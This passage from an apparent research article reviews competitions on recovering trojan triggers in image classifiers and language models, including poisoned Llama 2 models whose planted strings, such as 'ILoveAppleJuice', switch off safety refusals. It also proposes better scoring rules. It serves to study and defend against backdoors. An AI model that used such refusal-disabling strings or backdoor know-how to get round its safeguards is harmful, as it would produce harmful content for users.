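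The ranking did not show this failure. A team whose guesses always produced the target text and whose recall was 15% by luck would have had a combined score of 57.5%, close to the winner's 57.7%. Since most teams had a REASR close to 100%, small differences in recall probably decided much of the order at the top, and those differences were within the range that random sentences can reach. Suri, who came ninth of 26 on the smaller model, raised recall from about 13% to 16%, both within or close to that range.

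The high REASR is a real result because the teams did find inputs that made the model produce the target texts, though not the inputs the organisers had planted. Straznickas and colleagues also tested whether small changes to a planted trigger could make the target text more likely. Such changes existed for about two-thirds of the planted triggers in the final-phase model and 94.5% in the earlier practice model. A search for the most effective input will therefore usually move away from the planted trigger, even if it starts there.

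*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between how well a detector's triggers work and how closely they resemble the actual triggers grows with model size. The 2023 results can't show whether this is true, because recall was already near chance on both the 1.4-billion and the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

According to Straznickas and colleagues, the participants also had the exact target texts, some of the triggers and the original model from before the tampering. A buyer could not count on having any of these. They think detecting whether a model has been tampered with is probably much easier than recovering its triggers, but the 2023 challenge did not test this.

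### Pictures for human judges

In 2024, SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, hosted two competitions on finding triggers. One used the image classifier with 16 trojans mentioned earlier. For each of 12 known trojans, entrants had to produce ten pictures or captions to help people recognise the trigger. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who chose among eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the best earlier method had reached 49% and that one entry beat it.

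The organisers used human judges because *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) had found that people recognised triggers better and more consistently than CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

The results depended heavily on the type of trigger. These are the figures for FEUD, an entry that came second on average:

| Trigger type | Share of images on which the trojans worked | Judges who chose the right trigger | Average |
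|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry) | 92–98% | 82%, 92%, 45%, 17% | 59% |
| Style (jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain) | 82–100% | 13%, 5%, 27%, 5% | 12.5% |
| Natural object (fork, apple, sandwich, donut) | 31–43% | 85%, 3%, 88%, 76% | 63% |

A style trigger redraws the whole picture in a certain texture. FEUD's average on style triggers was exactly the chance level. Other methods also struggled with them, although at least one method helped the judges with every patch and natural object trigger. The style trojans were among the most reliable, so a strong trojan was not necessarily easy to recover. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the tools failed on styles or whether people can't name a texture from a picture of it.

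If 100 judges guessed at random, between 6 and 19% would usually be right, so the 17% for the strawberry is no evidence of success. The 3% for the apple is too low to be guessing, so FEUD's pictures apparently led the judges to a wrong answer. Having many judges makes the score for one set of pictures precise, but four triggers of each type are too few to show how FEUD would do on new ones.

The remaining four triggers were secret, and entrants could use any method to guess them. The answers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five entries got 15 of their 20 guesses right, and two of them found all four triggers. Entrants had no list of options, so a random guess would almost never be right. This makes the result much stronger evidence than a similar score on the multiple-choice test. However, the entrants knew each trojan's target class, and both entries that found all four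 triggers compared the trojaned network with clean ones.

One wrong guess was "boxing gloves", for a trojan whose target class was "punching bag". A network trained without a trojan may well associate the two, since they often appear in the same photograph. The method had probably found an association that the network had learned but that no attacker had planted.

### Strings that switch off refusals

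The other SaTML competition used five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained to refuse harmful requests. The organisers had planted a different string in each model that made it comply when a user added the string to any request. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, scored the 12 entries only by how well their strings worked. A separate model rated the safety of the answers to requests with the submitted string attached, and the entry with the lowest total safety rating across the five models won.

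The organisers also published what no string, random strings and the planted strings would score. This makes the results much easier to read:

| String | Total score | Share of the planted strings' effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| Random strings | about 4 | 17% |
| Third place (Cod) | −20.4 | 65% |
| Second place (Krystof Mitka) | −29.7 | 84% |
| First place (TML) | −33.4 | 91% |
| Planted strings | −37.7 | 100% |

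Four of the 12 entries did about as well as random strings or worse. This comparison is approximate because the figures for random strings come from a different set of questions.

Both leading entries compared the five models. All five came from the same base model, so differences between them helped show which word fragments the poisoning had affected. Rando and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would have such a set of models in practice. A month before the deadline, they had also announced that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English, and Mitka used this hint to complete one string. The third-placed team didn't compare the models, but it used harmful answers from a similar poisoned model that was already public. None of the top three results therefore shows what a buyer with a single suspicious model could do.

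The choice of score changes which team ranks higher on the fourth model. Mitka found the exact planted string, "ILoveAppleJuice", which scored −5.2. TML submitted a string that shared no word fragment with it and scored −7.1, a stronger effect. The competition's score therefore put TML ahead, but a score for resemblance to the planted string would have given Mitka full marks and TML nothing. TML found its string without comparing the models.

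It is unclear whether TML's string activated the trojan. Some strings also weaken refusals in models that nobody has poisoned, and another track of the 2023 challenge asked participants to get harmful answers from ordinary safety-trained models. Trying the string on a clean model with the same training would have helped settle the question, but all five models in the competition were poisoned.

### Partial, broad and invented triggers

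Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much of a trigger is needed to set off a trojan by trying random selections of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger from their scanner tests. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the trojan about half the time. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers conclude that a scanner needn't recover the exact trigger to expose a trojaned model.

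*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words completely different from the actual trigger also drew harmful responses from trojaned language models. As with TML's string, finding out whether such words activate the trojan or simply weaken the model's refusals requires testing them on a clean model.

A guess can also resemble the trigger without working. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model whose trigger is a theme, an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the theme, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book. It would not have activated the trojan because it lacked the obsessive tone. This guess would get some credit if scored on resemblance to the trigger, but none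 if scored on whether it activates the trojan. It would still be a useful lead for a human investigator.

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street opened a contest with a warm-up model and three other language models. The organisers told participants that each of the three had a hidden trigger, according to *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that about 15 people found the warm-up trojan and three fully solved the first of the other three models, but nobody fully solved the remaining two. The official warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi, so the organisers had not planted exactly the trigger they intended.

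*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reported solutions for all three models. According to the organisers, at least two of them were wrong or incomplete. Language models behave oddly on many unusual inputs, and someone who knows that a trigger exists will tend to take any odd behaviour as a sign of it. A contest without clean models can't measure how often this happens.

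### Rules for scoring triggers

**Publish the chance level.** The organisers should score the laziest entries that the rules allow, such as a mask over the whole image or sentences that resemble the training triggers. They can then rescale every result so that chance is 0 and a perfect answer is 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Result | Reported | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
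| Target label, 2022 | 98.6% | 6% | 98.5% |
| Planted triggers, 2023 | 16.7% | 14–17% | 0–3% |
| FEUD on natural objects, 2024 | 63% | 12.5% | 58% |
| FEUD on styles, 2024 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

If only the best guess counts, each additional guess raises the chance level, so the organisers have to calculate that level for the number of guesses they allow.

**Organisers should score a trigger's function separately from its resemblance to the actual trigger.** Averaging the two scores lets a team offset complete failure on one with success on the other, as in 2023. To measure function, the organisers should run each submitted trigger on inputs the team hasn't seen, using both the trojaned model and its matched clean model. If a string makes the trojaned model comply with 90% of harmful requests and the clean one with 85%, it exploits an ordinary weakness. If the clean model complies with only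 5%, the string has very probably activated the trojan. The organisers of the 2023 challenge could have done something similar by trying every guess on the original Pythia model.

It is still worth reporting how closely the recovered trigger resembles the planted one, since an investigator who wants to trace the poisoned data needs the planted trigger, not just one that works. Before the contest, the organisers should test which fragments and variants of their triggers work, and accept those as correct. Jane Street's organisers would probably have found this way that the word "pi" alone often worked.

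**Include clean models, and let teams answer "no trigger".** None of the four competitions from 2022 to 2024 had clean models in its trigger task, so inventing a trigger cost nothing. Suppose instead that a correct trigger earns one point, "no trigger" earns none and a wrong trigger costs k points. A team that thinks its trigger is correct with probability q gains on average by submitting it only if

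q > k / (1 + k)

A wrong trigger loses k times as many points as a correct one earns. With k = 1, a team should submit a trigger if it thinks the trigger is more likely right than wrong, and with k = 4 it should be at least 80% sure. Answering "no trigger" for a trojaned model earns nothing, so a team can also miss points by being too cautious.

*Patronus* (2025), a method for finding triggers in pre-trained language models, reports false alarms on clean models separately from unintended triggers in trojaned ones. It found no false alarms on 15 clean models, which is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 18%. In the trojaned models, a longer search found more of the planted triggers, but it could also turn up words that no attacker had planted. The researchers could tell the two apart because they had planted the triggers themselves. A buyer wouldn't know which triggers had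 been planted, and would have to investigate every word the search returned.
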